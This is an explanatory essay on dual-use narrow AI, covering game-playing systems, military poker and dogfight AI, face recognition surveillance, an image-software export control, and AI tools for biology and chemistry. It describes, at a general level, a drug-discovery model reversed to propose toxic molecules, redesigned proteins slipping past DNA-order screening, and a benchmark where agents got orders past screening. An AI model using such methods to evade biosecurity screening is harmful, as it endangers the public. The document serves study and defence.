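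AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced in 2022, looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. AlphaTensor turns the search for such shortcuts into a game for one player. The position is a three-dimensional array of numbers, T, that encodes the problem. Each move subtracts a simple array built from three lists of numbers, and corresponds to one multiplication. The player wins by reaching zero everywhere, which means having found a way to write

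$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

where R is the number of moves, and hence of multiplications. AlphaTensor found thousands of methods for some sizes of matrix. When the researchers rewarded it for actual running time, it also found methods that ran faster on particular chips than those people had designed.

AlphaDev plays a game in which each move adds an instruction to a computer program, and the reward depends on whether the program works and how fast it is. The game is hard because one wrong instruction can ruin the whole algorithm (Mankowitz, 2023). AlphaDev found new algorithms for sorting, a basic operation that computers perform trillions of times a day (Google DeepMind, 2023). VentureBeat reports speed gains of 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for those of more than 250,000 elements. The purpose was to save computing power, since microchips are approaching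 their physical limits, according to *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023).

None of these projects reused AlphaZero's chess weights. AlphaDev's designers kept most of AlphaZero's network design and training settings, but they changed the parts of the network that process the input and make predictions, then trained it on the new game. The published description of the method was far more useful than the chess weights, which would not help someone who stole them to compress a video or sort a list.

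The chess engine argument assumes that a system's outputs are only moves in a game. This is false for AlphaDev, which learns in almost the same way as AlphaZero but outputs code that other computers run. AlphaDev is still not worrying, because it writes short routines and was rewarded for making them correct and fast. But its safety depends on those facts and cannot be inferred from the safety of AlphaZero.

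The main obstacle to reusing the method is usually scoring the results. A computer can check a chess result, a multiplication scheme or a sorting routine in a fraction of a second, and can do so millions of times. Nobody can do that with a military campaign or the spread of a disease, so anyone applying the method to them needs a simulator, and the program will learn the simulator's errors.

### Poker and military planning

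Military interest in game-playing AI has centred on poker more than chess because poker players, like commanders, don't know everything about their opponents' position. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em. Tuomas Sandholm, the professor who led the project, founded a company called Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt the technology for government use. In August 2018 it received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019). The intended uses included war games and simulations for exploring strategy.

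Sandholm and a doctoral student, Noam Brown, then built Pluribus, which beat five professionals at once over 10,000 hands. It works out a rough overall strategy, or blueprint, by playing against copies of itself, and after the first round of betting it also searches a few moves ahead. The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019) explains that a player who bets only with good cards is easy to read, so Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold and balances its play across them. These methods would be useful against any opponent trying to guess one's intentions.

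Facebook, which employed Brown and helped to pay for Pluribus, promised that the program's poker-specific code would not be used in defence applications. Brown told Quartz that "this is a poker bot", and Sandholm said that the code written for Pluribus could only play poker, but both said that the underlying techniques were general. Facebook's promise therefore covered only the poker code, which had no military use, and not the techniques. The Army and the National Science Foundation had paid for the mathematics, and Sandholm's slides on Libratus had already listed "war gaming" and tactical planning as possible applications.

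The Department of Defense was still looking for this kind of system in May 2026, when it published *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026), a call to small businesses. The call is for a planning engine that learns by self-play in a detailed simulation and computes approximate Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no side can do better by changing only its own. According to what appears to be the full text, on the contracting site G2Xchange, the engine must produce better plans than expert human planners, and the most important criterion is that it beats experienced human opponents. It must also scale from single air battles to operations with thousands of vehicles and weapons, while running on ordinary workstations. Commanders must be able to understand its reasons, so it cannot be a single large neural network.

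Applicants needed a working prototype and results against human experts, which suggests that the Pentagon thought such prototypes existed. The requirement doesn't show that they work well in real wars. Poker has fixed rules and an agreed value for every chip, but people building a war simulator have to guess how a missile battery performs and how much each side cares about losing it.

### Dogfights in simulators and in the air

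Air combat is the best-documented case of researchers moving a learning program from a simulated contest to a real weapon. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from several teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA (2023).

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how one team trained its entry. The team trained separate networks for different parts of a dogfight and added a higher-level program that chose between them from moment to moment. It also used curriculum learning, which moves from easy problems to harder ones, and soft actor-critic, a published training method not specific to aircraft. Much of what the team had to add was specific to air combat, including the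 reward and the choice of skills to practise.

The real flights used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can control it. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first tests in which AI flew a real F-16 in close combat against one with a human pilot. A human sat in the X-62A's cockpit for safety. Officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that the AI had done well, but they withheld its record of wins and losses on national security grounds. The public therefore knows that the AI can fly a dogfight, but not whether it is better than a good pilot.

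In the 2020 simulator, each program knew exactly where its opponent was, but a real fighter has to find its opponent with sensors that can miss things. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used infrared sensor data to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The kit does not change the jet's core software, which should make it easier to convert other jets. The next step is to test several agents at once, to prepare for human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft.

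Getting from the simulator contest to an ordinary F-16 took six years and the help of a major air force. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out that what an agent learns carries over to a real aircraft only as far as the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons resemble the real ones. It adds that research on using reinforcement learning for combat beyond visual range still deals mostly with one-on-one fights. DARPA's programme manager said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

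Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Edwards Air Force Base that dogfighting was only the first problem they used for testing AI in the air, and that the lessons apply to any task given to an autonomous system. That is plausible for lessons about testing, such as how to hand control back to a pilot safely. The learned skill transfers much less easily, and a network trained to dogfight would need new training to fly a bombing mission.

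### Teaching an image recogniser something new

Image recognisers are much easier to repurpose than game players, because their weights are reusable. A recogniser works in two stages. Most of the network turns a picture x into a list of numbers, f(x), called features, which respond to things like edges, textures, wheels and windows. A small final layer then uses the features to decide what the picture shows. For a single class, such as "truck", the calculation can be as simple as

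$$p = \sigma(w \cdot f(x) + b)$$

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, b is a single number that makes the class more or less likely overall, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1.

To add a new class, a programmer can leave f alone and learn only w and b. ResNet-50, a common design, has about 25 million weights but produces only 2,048 features, so a new class needs just 2,049 new numbers. With so few numbers to learn, a few dozen labelled photographs may be enough for a class that looks distinctive, and an ordinary laptop can do the training in minutes. This method doesn't work for AlphaZero, because its features describe chess positions and hardly anything else looks like one.

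The shortcut works less well when the new pictures look very different from the old ones. A network trained on street-level photographs may have poor features for trucks seen from above in infrared. The programmer then has to retrain more of the network, which takes more examples.

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects. Google supplied technology based on TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, and said the work was for non-offensive purposes. The general approach was the same as for commercial photographs, but people had to label large amounts of drone video before a network could learn from it.

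Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its Maven contract, which ended the following year. Maven continued with other contractors and grew into a system that helps select targets. The Pentagon lost the help of Google's engineers but could keep using TensorFlow, which anyone can download.

Face recognition is even easier to turn to a new use, because the system can recognize a new person without further training. The network turns each face into a list of numbers and is trained so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists. The software reports a match when the difference between two lists falls below a threshold. One photograph is enough to add a person, whether that person is the owner of a phone or a critic of a government.

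The two uses do need different thresholds. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That is fine for a phone, which compares each face with only one owner. A street camera that checks 100,000 passers-by against a list of 1,000 people makes 100 million comparisons, which would produce about 100 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the people on the list. The operator can change the threshold in seconds, and a police force that cares little about stopping the wrong people can set it wherever it likes.

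Mass surveillance has also involved other kinds of repurposing. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites and let police forces search them by face. Few of the people who had posted pictures for their friends expected this use. In China, police have used face recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and companies have built classifiers meant to detect whether a face is Uyghur, which technically just means adding a class to a recogniser.

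### An export control on image-recognition software

In January 2020 the US government began to treat one narrow image-recognition tool as a dual-use good. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), required a licence to export the software to any country except Canada, apart from some exports to the US government's own agencies. The bureau put the software in a temporary category for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

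The rule covered software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, and three-dimensional scans of surfaces. It applied only to software that did all of the following:

1. It let users pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to create positive and negative examples.
2. It adjusted the positive examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
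3. It trained a network to detect the object from the examples.
4. It used the trained network to find more such objects in the imagery.

So the control applied to a tool for making detectors, whatever the detectors were for. This makes sense because recognisers learn new classes easily. An analyst could use the same tool to find swimming pools one day and missile launchers the next, and a control on missile-launcher detectors alone would not have covered the tool. But a developer could apparently avoid the definition simply by leaving out the graphical interface and asking users to type commands.

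The control was meant to be temporary while the government sought agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, noted in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that companies in any of those countries might be affected. The group made little progress on the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and left too little time for discussion in 2021. The bureau extended the control twice, until January 6, 2023. To extend it again, the bureau would have had to publish a special finding by a senior official.

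The control seems to have lapsed on that date. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, still gives 2023 as the end date and shows no amendment since January 2022. The software is still in the table, but entries can stay there after their end dates, as one for an epoxy resin has since 2016. Unless the bureau moved the software to another category, it is now in the default class for goods that the control list does not mention, which exporters can usually ship without a licence.

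### How much harm does the AI add?

An obvious objection to all these examples is that almost any technology is dual-use. Trucks carry both vegetables and soldiers, and nobody thinks that trucks need a special safety regime for that reason. The objection is right that the label "dual-use" settles very little. A better test is to ask how much harm the AI adds over the next best tool:

$$\text{added harm} = \text{expected harm with the AI} - \text{expected harm with the next best tool}$$

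Expected harm is probability times severity, so a tool can be far better for misuse than the alternatives and still add little expected harm. Chess engines help people cheat far better than any human accomplice could, but the damage is a few spoiled tournaments. A 1.7% improvement in sorting long lists gives criminals the same small benefit as everyone else.

Face recognition does far worse on this test. The next best way to look for people on camera is to hire guards. If a city has 10,000 cameras and one guard can watch ten screens, it needs 1,000 guards at a time, or 3,000 a day in three shifts. Even then, no guard could remember a list of 1,000 faces. Software can check every face against the whole list at a cost most governments can afford. Before AI, governments could spy on their citizens, but they could not follow so many people at once.

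The result for fighter aircraft is less clear. The next best tool is a human pilot, and because the win–loss record is secret, outsiders can't tell how much better or worse the AI is. But AI could add to the harm even if it were only as good as the average pilot. Pilots take years to train, and governments hesitate to lose them, while copies of a program cost almost nothing. The aircraft would still be expensive, which limits this effect. The planning engine the Pentagon wants is at an earlier stage. According to the call, human planners explore only a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible plans, but searching more plans helps only if the engine finds better ones.

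Automatic analysis of satellite pictures, the technique behind the export-controlled software, could add a great deal to a military's ability to find targets. An export control can restrict a product that uses this technique, but the technique itself was already in textbooks by 2020. If a foreign buyer can get similar software elsewhere, or build it from free libraries, one American product adds hardly anything. The law firm Akin Gump (2020) suggested that experts comment on such foreign availability before the bureau settled the rule.

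The test has a weakness when tools improve in small steps. If each year's version makes an attacker 5% more effective than the last, every release looks harmless compared with what was already available, yet after ten years the attacker is 63% more effective. Comparing each system with the tools people had before AI, as well as with last year's version, would avoid this mistake. The gain also depends on the user. A government with thousands of image analysts may gain little from a good image-recognition system, but a militia with none could gain a lot.

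## Can AI tools for biology and chemistry contribute to a catastrophe?

AI tools for biology and chemistry could contribute to a catastrophe, although nobody has publicly shown one producing a working weapon. They are the best reason not to assume that narrow systems are safe. Unlike a chess move, a design for a toxin or virus could hurt people if somebody made it. A virus also copies itself, so a single success could kill thousands of people.

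### What a biological design tool learns and produces

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" for a system that is trained on biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Cells use 20 main kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does.

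A protein language model learns from millions of natural sequences. During training, an algorithm hides some of the letters and adjusts the weights so that the network guesses them better. Evolution has removed most proteins that don't work, so a network that guesses well has learned something about which sequences do. Genome models learn in a similar way from DNA, which has four letters, usually by predicting each letter from the ones before it. Such a model gives a whole sequence x, with T letters, the probability

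$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). It generates a new sequence one letter at a time, based on the probability it assigns to each possible next letter.

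Other tools design proteins to a user's specification. For example, the user might name a target, and the tool proposes proteins that should stick to it. The results often work, even when they look very different from anything in nature. A model called ProGen designed working enzymes that matched natural ones at as few as 31% of their positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than proteins from earlier methods. These abilities are useful because many drugs work by sticking to a protein.

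The designs these tools produce are only text. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy centre, describes them as digital predictions that do no physical harm themselves. Someone still has to make the molecule or organism and test whether it does what the model predicted.

Chan and colleagues also warn against treating all biological design as one ability. Predicting a protein's shape, designing a protein, writing a whole genome and making a living organism are separate achievements. Making an organism that is dangerous to people is another, since even a completely new sequence can be harmless.

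### Raising the ceiling and widening access

A chatbot and a design tool could add to the danger in different ways. Sandbrink argues that chatbots mainly widen access to what experts can already do, by explaining the science, suggesting plans and helping with experiments that go wrong. Design tools mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that the most skilled people could cause. Sandbrink sets out the combinations in a grid, which in simplified form is:

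| | Without chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can do what experts can do today |
| **With design tools** | Experts can do worse harm than today | More people can do that worse harm |

The bottom-right cell is much worse than the other three because the two effects multiply. Expected harm is roughly

$$\text{people able to attack} \times \text{chance that each one does} \times \text{harm per attack}$$

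If chatbots made ten times as many people capable of an attack, and design tools made each attack ten times as harmful, expected harm would rise a hundredfold. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why assessing either technology alone would be a mistake.

The argument that AI tools could enable pathogens worse than any in nature rests partly on a hypothesis about evolution. Some biologists think that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly, which a designer might be able to avoid. Both the trade-off and the possibility of avoiding it are uncertain, and Sandbrink described the risks in 2023 as still largely speculative.

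The argument about the ceiling also applies to governments. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never put them in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. A government might find such weapons more attractive if design tools made them predictable. Governments also have the laboratories and staff that a lone attacker lacks, so they are the users most likely to benefit from a better design.

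Chatbots and design tools may not keep their separate roles. If design tools start to produce designs that work the first time, users will need less testing and less skill, so these tools will widen access too. Sandbrink also expected that language models trained further on biological data might become the best design tools.

### The drug-discovery model with a reversed objective

The best-known demonstration of misuse came from chemistry. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them by their predicted effects. MegaSyn normally used toxicity data to avoid harmful molecules, but two of the company's scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, made it seek them instead.

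Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that drug-discovery software running on a 2015 Mac produced 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, many of which the model predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina, one of the researchers, said the work was no different from what their company did every day to look for drugs. The researchers and two colleagues published a commentary on the experiment in 2022.

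The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, and they decided against further computer work to pick out the most promising ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, objected that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory repeatedly failed in practice. Toxicity predictions are also least reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data, and the candidates may have included many such molecules.

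Although the experiment is weak evidence about weapons, it is strong evidence that a narrow model can be put to harmful use. Reversing a chess engine's objective would only make it lose games. MegaSyn was useful for medicine because it could predict what harms people, and anyone who could change its objective could use the same knowledge to cause harm. This required neither extra training for a harmful purpose nor a powerful computer.

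Chemical weapons already exist, so the tool's long list of possible new ones adds little danger unless some have an important advantage over the old ones, and the experiment did not examine whether any do. A poison also harms only the people it reaches, so killing thousands takes a lot of it and some way to spread it. The possibility of catastrophe depends mostly on biology. As Sandbrink points out, biological agents may be more dangerous than chemical ones because some can pass from person to person.

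### Redesigned proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Most laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA order it from a company, and many of these companies screen their orders. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes two kinds of check. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for further review. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

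Comparing sequences works well as long as dangerous sequences resemble known ones. Design tools might produce dangerous sequences that don't, much as rewording an essay can defeat software that looks for copied sentences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The Microsoft-led team used open-source software to redesign hazardous proteins on a computer, aiming to change each protein's sequence while keeping its shape. They produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and submitted them to the screening software that DNA companies use. The software could not detect them reliably.

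Wittmann and colleagues then worked with the companies to repair the software before publishing. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the repaired versions caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The 3% miss rate overstates the chance that a buyer who needs several sequences would evade screening, because all of them have to get through. If misses were independent, someone who ordered two would have a 99.9% chance of having at least one flagged. But this protection exists only at companies that use the repaired software.

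Nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. The researchers judged them by predicted shape, but a protein can have the right predicted shape and still not work. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) describe later laboratory work that tried the same approach on harmless proteins. That work suggested that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to get past repaired screening software while keeping the protein working. They also put the software through a harder test and concluded that repaired screening is effective against the design tools in wide use today.

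The same researchers expect this protection to weaken. If future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, comparing sequences will no longer help. *Beyond sequence similarity*, published in May 2026, therefore proposes software that predicts what a sequence does. The paper recommends starting with toxins, which are simpler than most other biological threats, and argues that the task is feasible because physics and chemistry rule out most sequences. Wittmann and colleagues say no such software is ready for use yet.

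This episode is the most encouraging of the main experiments because the researchers found a weakness and fixed most of it before anyone is known to have used it. It also shows that a design tool can cause trouble without inventing a new kind of weapon, since disguising an old one may be enough.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

A whole genome is harder to design than a protein. McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages* that a protein is a self-contained chain, while even the simplest genomes contain several genes that have to work together, so one bad choice can ruin an otherwise good design. When the Arc Institute first released Evo 2, its designs for larger genomes existed only on a computer.

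In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, starting from a small, well-studied natural one. The work first appeared in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. The researchers built nearly 300 of the designs, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, and 16 of them (about 5%) produced working viruses.

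A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus, which a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not do. One design also used a protein from a distantly related virus to package its DNA, a change that could easily have broken the virus.

This result falls far short of designing a human pathogen. Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the new viruses were more than 90% similar to existing ones and could infect only one species of bacterium. The model had not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. Testing was also unusually easy, because a scientist can see within hours whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria in a dish, but a test in a dish cannot show how a virus would spread through a city. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked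 in the laboratory.

Still, the 16 working viruses show that a narrow model can write a complete, functional genome. A 5% success rate is enough for a research group that can make a few hundred attempts.

### How many tools have safeguards

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had safeguards of any kind. Many biological tools have no obvious harmful use, though, so the low figure is less worrying than it may seem.

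A second study is more informative because its researchers tried to find dangerous tools. They counted 1,107 tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the best in detail. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best tools (about 13) had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those (8) were fully open source, so anyone can download them.

The count is small, so one or two disputed judgements would change the percentages noticeably. More worryingly, Chan and colleagues report that the study found no link between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get. If developers had been holding back their most dangerous tools, those would have been harder to get. The number of tools is also growing quickly, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* is a continuing project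 that builds on this study.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics accept that AI can produce designs but doubt that a lack of designs is what stops people from making biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a chain of stages: a harmful or reckless intention, an idea, biological data, a living organism, and growing and testing that organism. A design tool helps mainly with the data stage.

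A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a group which has decided to attack must get through five stages, and has a 20% chance at each. Its overall chance is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 0.03%. A perfect design tool would make one of those stages certain and raise the overall chance to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. That is five times higher but still very low, and no further improvement in design could raise it. The real stages are not independent and nobody knows the true probabilities, but the general point stands. Removing one obstacle helps much less when several others remain.

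Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s, even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Making such weapons is difficult partly because it requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people seldom write down. Sandbrink distinguishes manual skills, such as pipetting, from knowledge that people could put into words but usually don't, such as small adjustments to a procedure. AI can help more easily with the second kind.

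The most authoritative statement of the sceptical view is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. According to a summary in the Connected Ideas Project, a technology policy newsletter, the report found that AI tools could improve the design of individual molecules, including toxins, but were far from able to design a new working virus. It also found that the tools helped most with design and did little to help with the physical work of building and testing.

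One reason is that high-quality biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report. A genome model can train on trillions of letters of DNA without learning much about how a virus behaves in a population, because the sequences don't include that information. The National Academies also found a distinct lack of research measuring the risks of these tools, which weakens alarming and reassuring claims equally.

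### What has changed since the 2025 report

The claim about viruses became outdated fastest. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced the National Academies' report in March 2025, and King and colleagues presented their bacteriophages six months later. "Far beyond" was clearly too strong for something that was done in its simplest form the same year. Still, the committee was not exactly wrong, since those viruses were close relatives of a natural one and harmless to people.

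The finding about physical work has held up better. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI gives real help, but mostly with digital tasks. In one trial, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with language models from mid-2025. Those with the models were not significantly more likely to finish, though they made slightly more progress. In a 2026 study of work done entirely on computers, beginners with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies tested chatbots, but they suggest that the remaining obstacles for users of design tools are also in laboratory work.

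One later analysis argues that the trial understates the risk and that people exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. The size of the effect and its practical importance "remain contested", as Hattab (2026) writes in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*.

Security experts' opinions have shifted more than the laboratory evidence has. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They worried most about AI helping less skilled attackers, a concern that applies more to chatbots and agents than to design tools alone.

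### Agents that can operate the tools

Most biological design tools are hard to use. A user may need to install research software, format the input correctly and know which of a hundred outputs to examine further. This difficulty has kept many people from using the tools, though nobody intended it as a safeguard.

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI agents can now run specialised biological tools and laboratory equipment for users who give instructions in ordinary language. An agent can break a goal into steps, choose a tool for each, read the results and try again. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The company does not make that ability generally available in its most capable model.

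Chan and colleagues describe several results that go beyond design:

- CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating agents, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments.
- On a benchmark called ABC-Bench, every agent tested beat the typical human expert at designing pieces of DNA, at automating laboratory work and at getting orders past screening.
- In three laboratory trials, instructions written by an OpenAI model directed a robot that assembled DNA correctly.
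- BioMARS, which combines agents with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

These systems matter because they help with the stages that design tools don't. In the invented example above, a perfect design tool raised the chance of success from 0.03% to 0.16%. If an agent also doubled the chance at each of the other four stages, from 20% to 40%, the overall chance of success would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, which is 80 times the original figure. Modest help at every stage can raise the chance of success more than perfect help at one.

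An agent also combines Sandbrink's two kinds of risk, since it can give more people access to the tools that might raise the ceiling of harm. It is unclear how far this has gone. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier chat interfaces make biological tools to use, or on whether beginners or experts gain more. Robots that can grow cells are also expensive, and most people do not have one.

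A narrow tool can become more dangerous without changing. A developer might have released a biological design tool in 2023 on the reasonable assumption that only specialists could use it. By 2026, an AI agent might be able to run the same tool for someone who has never studied biology. Anyone assessing a narrow tool therefore has to consider what other software could do with it, and repeat the assessment as that software improves.

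Agents do offer defenders one advantage, because a company that runs an agent on its own computers can see what people ask it to do, while the developer of a downloaded tool cannot. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* adds that Anthropic described the users as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. The cases show that monitoring can find worrying work, but also that a user's intentions are hard to judge from a conversation. Nobody can monitor an agent this way if its weights are public and it runs on the user's own machine.

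### Keeping data and tools from the wrong people

One proposed safeguard is to leave hazardous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, hoping this would make the model poor at designing them. This protection has not lasted in open models, because others can train them further and restore some of what the developers left out.

Scientists also don't know how much a model can work out from related data. Allison Berke, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, asks whether a model would need data on a particular group of viruses to recreate a dangerous virus from that group, or could extrapolate from viruses in general. According to Pappas, Berke thinks the second possibility would be harder to guard against.

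In a related proposal, Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues recommend tiered access to training data, with the tightest limits on data that could teach a model how to make viruses spread more easily or resist treatment. Laboratories already handle the most dangerous pathogens this way. One advantage is that most biological data could stay open. Data on what makes a virus dangerous are also slow and expensive to produce, so there may be few such datasets to protect.

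Managed access applies the same idea to the tools. The developer keeps the weights and lets approved users run the model over the internet. For example, Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo to selected researchers. After their experiment with toxic molecules, Urbina and Ekins suggested waiting lists, to allow time to check people's credentials, and limits on how many molecules a user could generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that such rules could be premature until somebody shows that the technology would help to make weapons.

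Managed access burdens honest scientists, especially those at small institutions who may struggle to prove their credentials. This is a serious objection to restricting all biological tools, but a much weaker one to restricting only the dozen or so with high potential for misuse.

Most work on AI and biology has focused on malicious users, but a pathogen that escapes by accident spreads in the same way as one released deliberately. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues that AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that mean no harm. It recommends that users show they meet laboratory safety standards before they get access to high-risk models.

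### Screening and thresholds

Unlike safeguards on the model, screening DNA orders works whichever tool produced the design, including tools that are already public. For that reason, Sandbrink wanted governments to make screening compulsory. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have since put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026), though many companies still screen voluntarily. Screening is probably the best single safeguard, at least while comparing sequences still works.

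None of these measures includes a threshold for when a tool is dangerous enough to need them. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report by Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026), proposes "if-then" rules that pair a specific ability a tool might gain with the policy response that should follow. As an invented example, if a tool could reliably design working genomes for viruses that infect animals, its developer would have to restrict it to approved laboratories. Governments would agree on the response in advance so that they wouldn't have to start the debate after the ability appeared.

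The National Academies had recommended a similar strategy in 2025, but theirs covered data as well as abilities. If someone collected a dataset that could teach a model something dangerous, officials would start watching for models that had learned it. Participants in expert workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported rules of this kind.

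Thresholds based on what a narrow tool can do make more sense than the one in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which was based on the computing power used to train a biological model. MegaSyn ran on an old Mac, and a small model trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on plant data.

But abilities are harder to measure than computing power. The most direct test of whether a tool can design a dangerous virus would be to make the virus, which no responsible laboratory would do for this purpose and which could violate international treaties. Researchers must use harmless substitutes, as King and colleagues did with viruses that infect bacteria, and then guess how far the results apply. Berke told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly early signs of an ability to design viruses would develop into the full ability.

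Steph Guerra, who led another RAND report on biological attacks, told Owens in August 2026 that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Open tools have to be tested before release, because nobody can recall published weights.

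## What harm have narrow systems done in ordinary use?

Narrow AI systems in ordinary use have contributed to harming tens of thousands of people, usually one person or one family at a time. In most of the best-documented cases, hospital staff, police officers or civil servants were doing routine work with software they thought was useful.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three people who die in US hospitals has it, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program to predict sepsis. It uses a fairly simple statistical formula to recalculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

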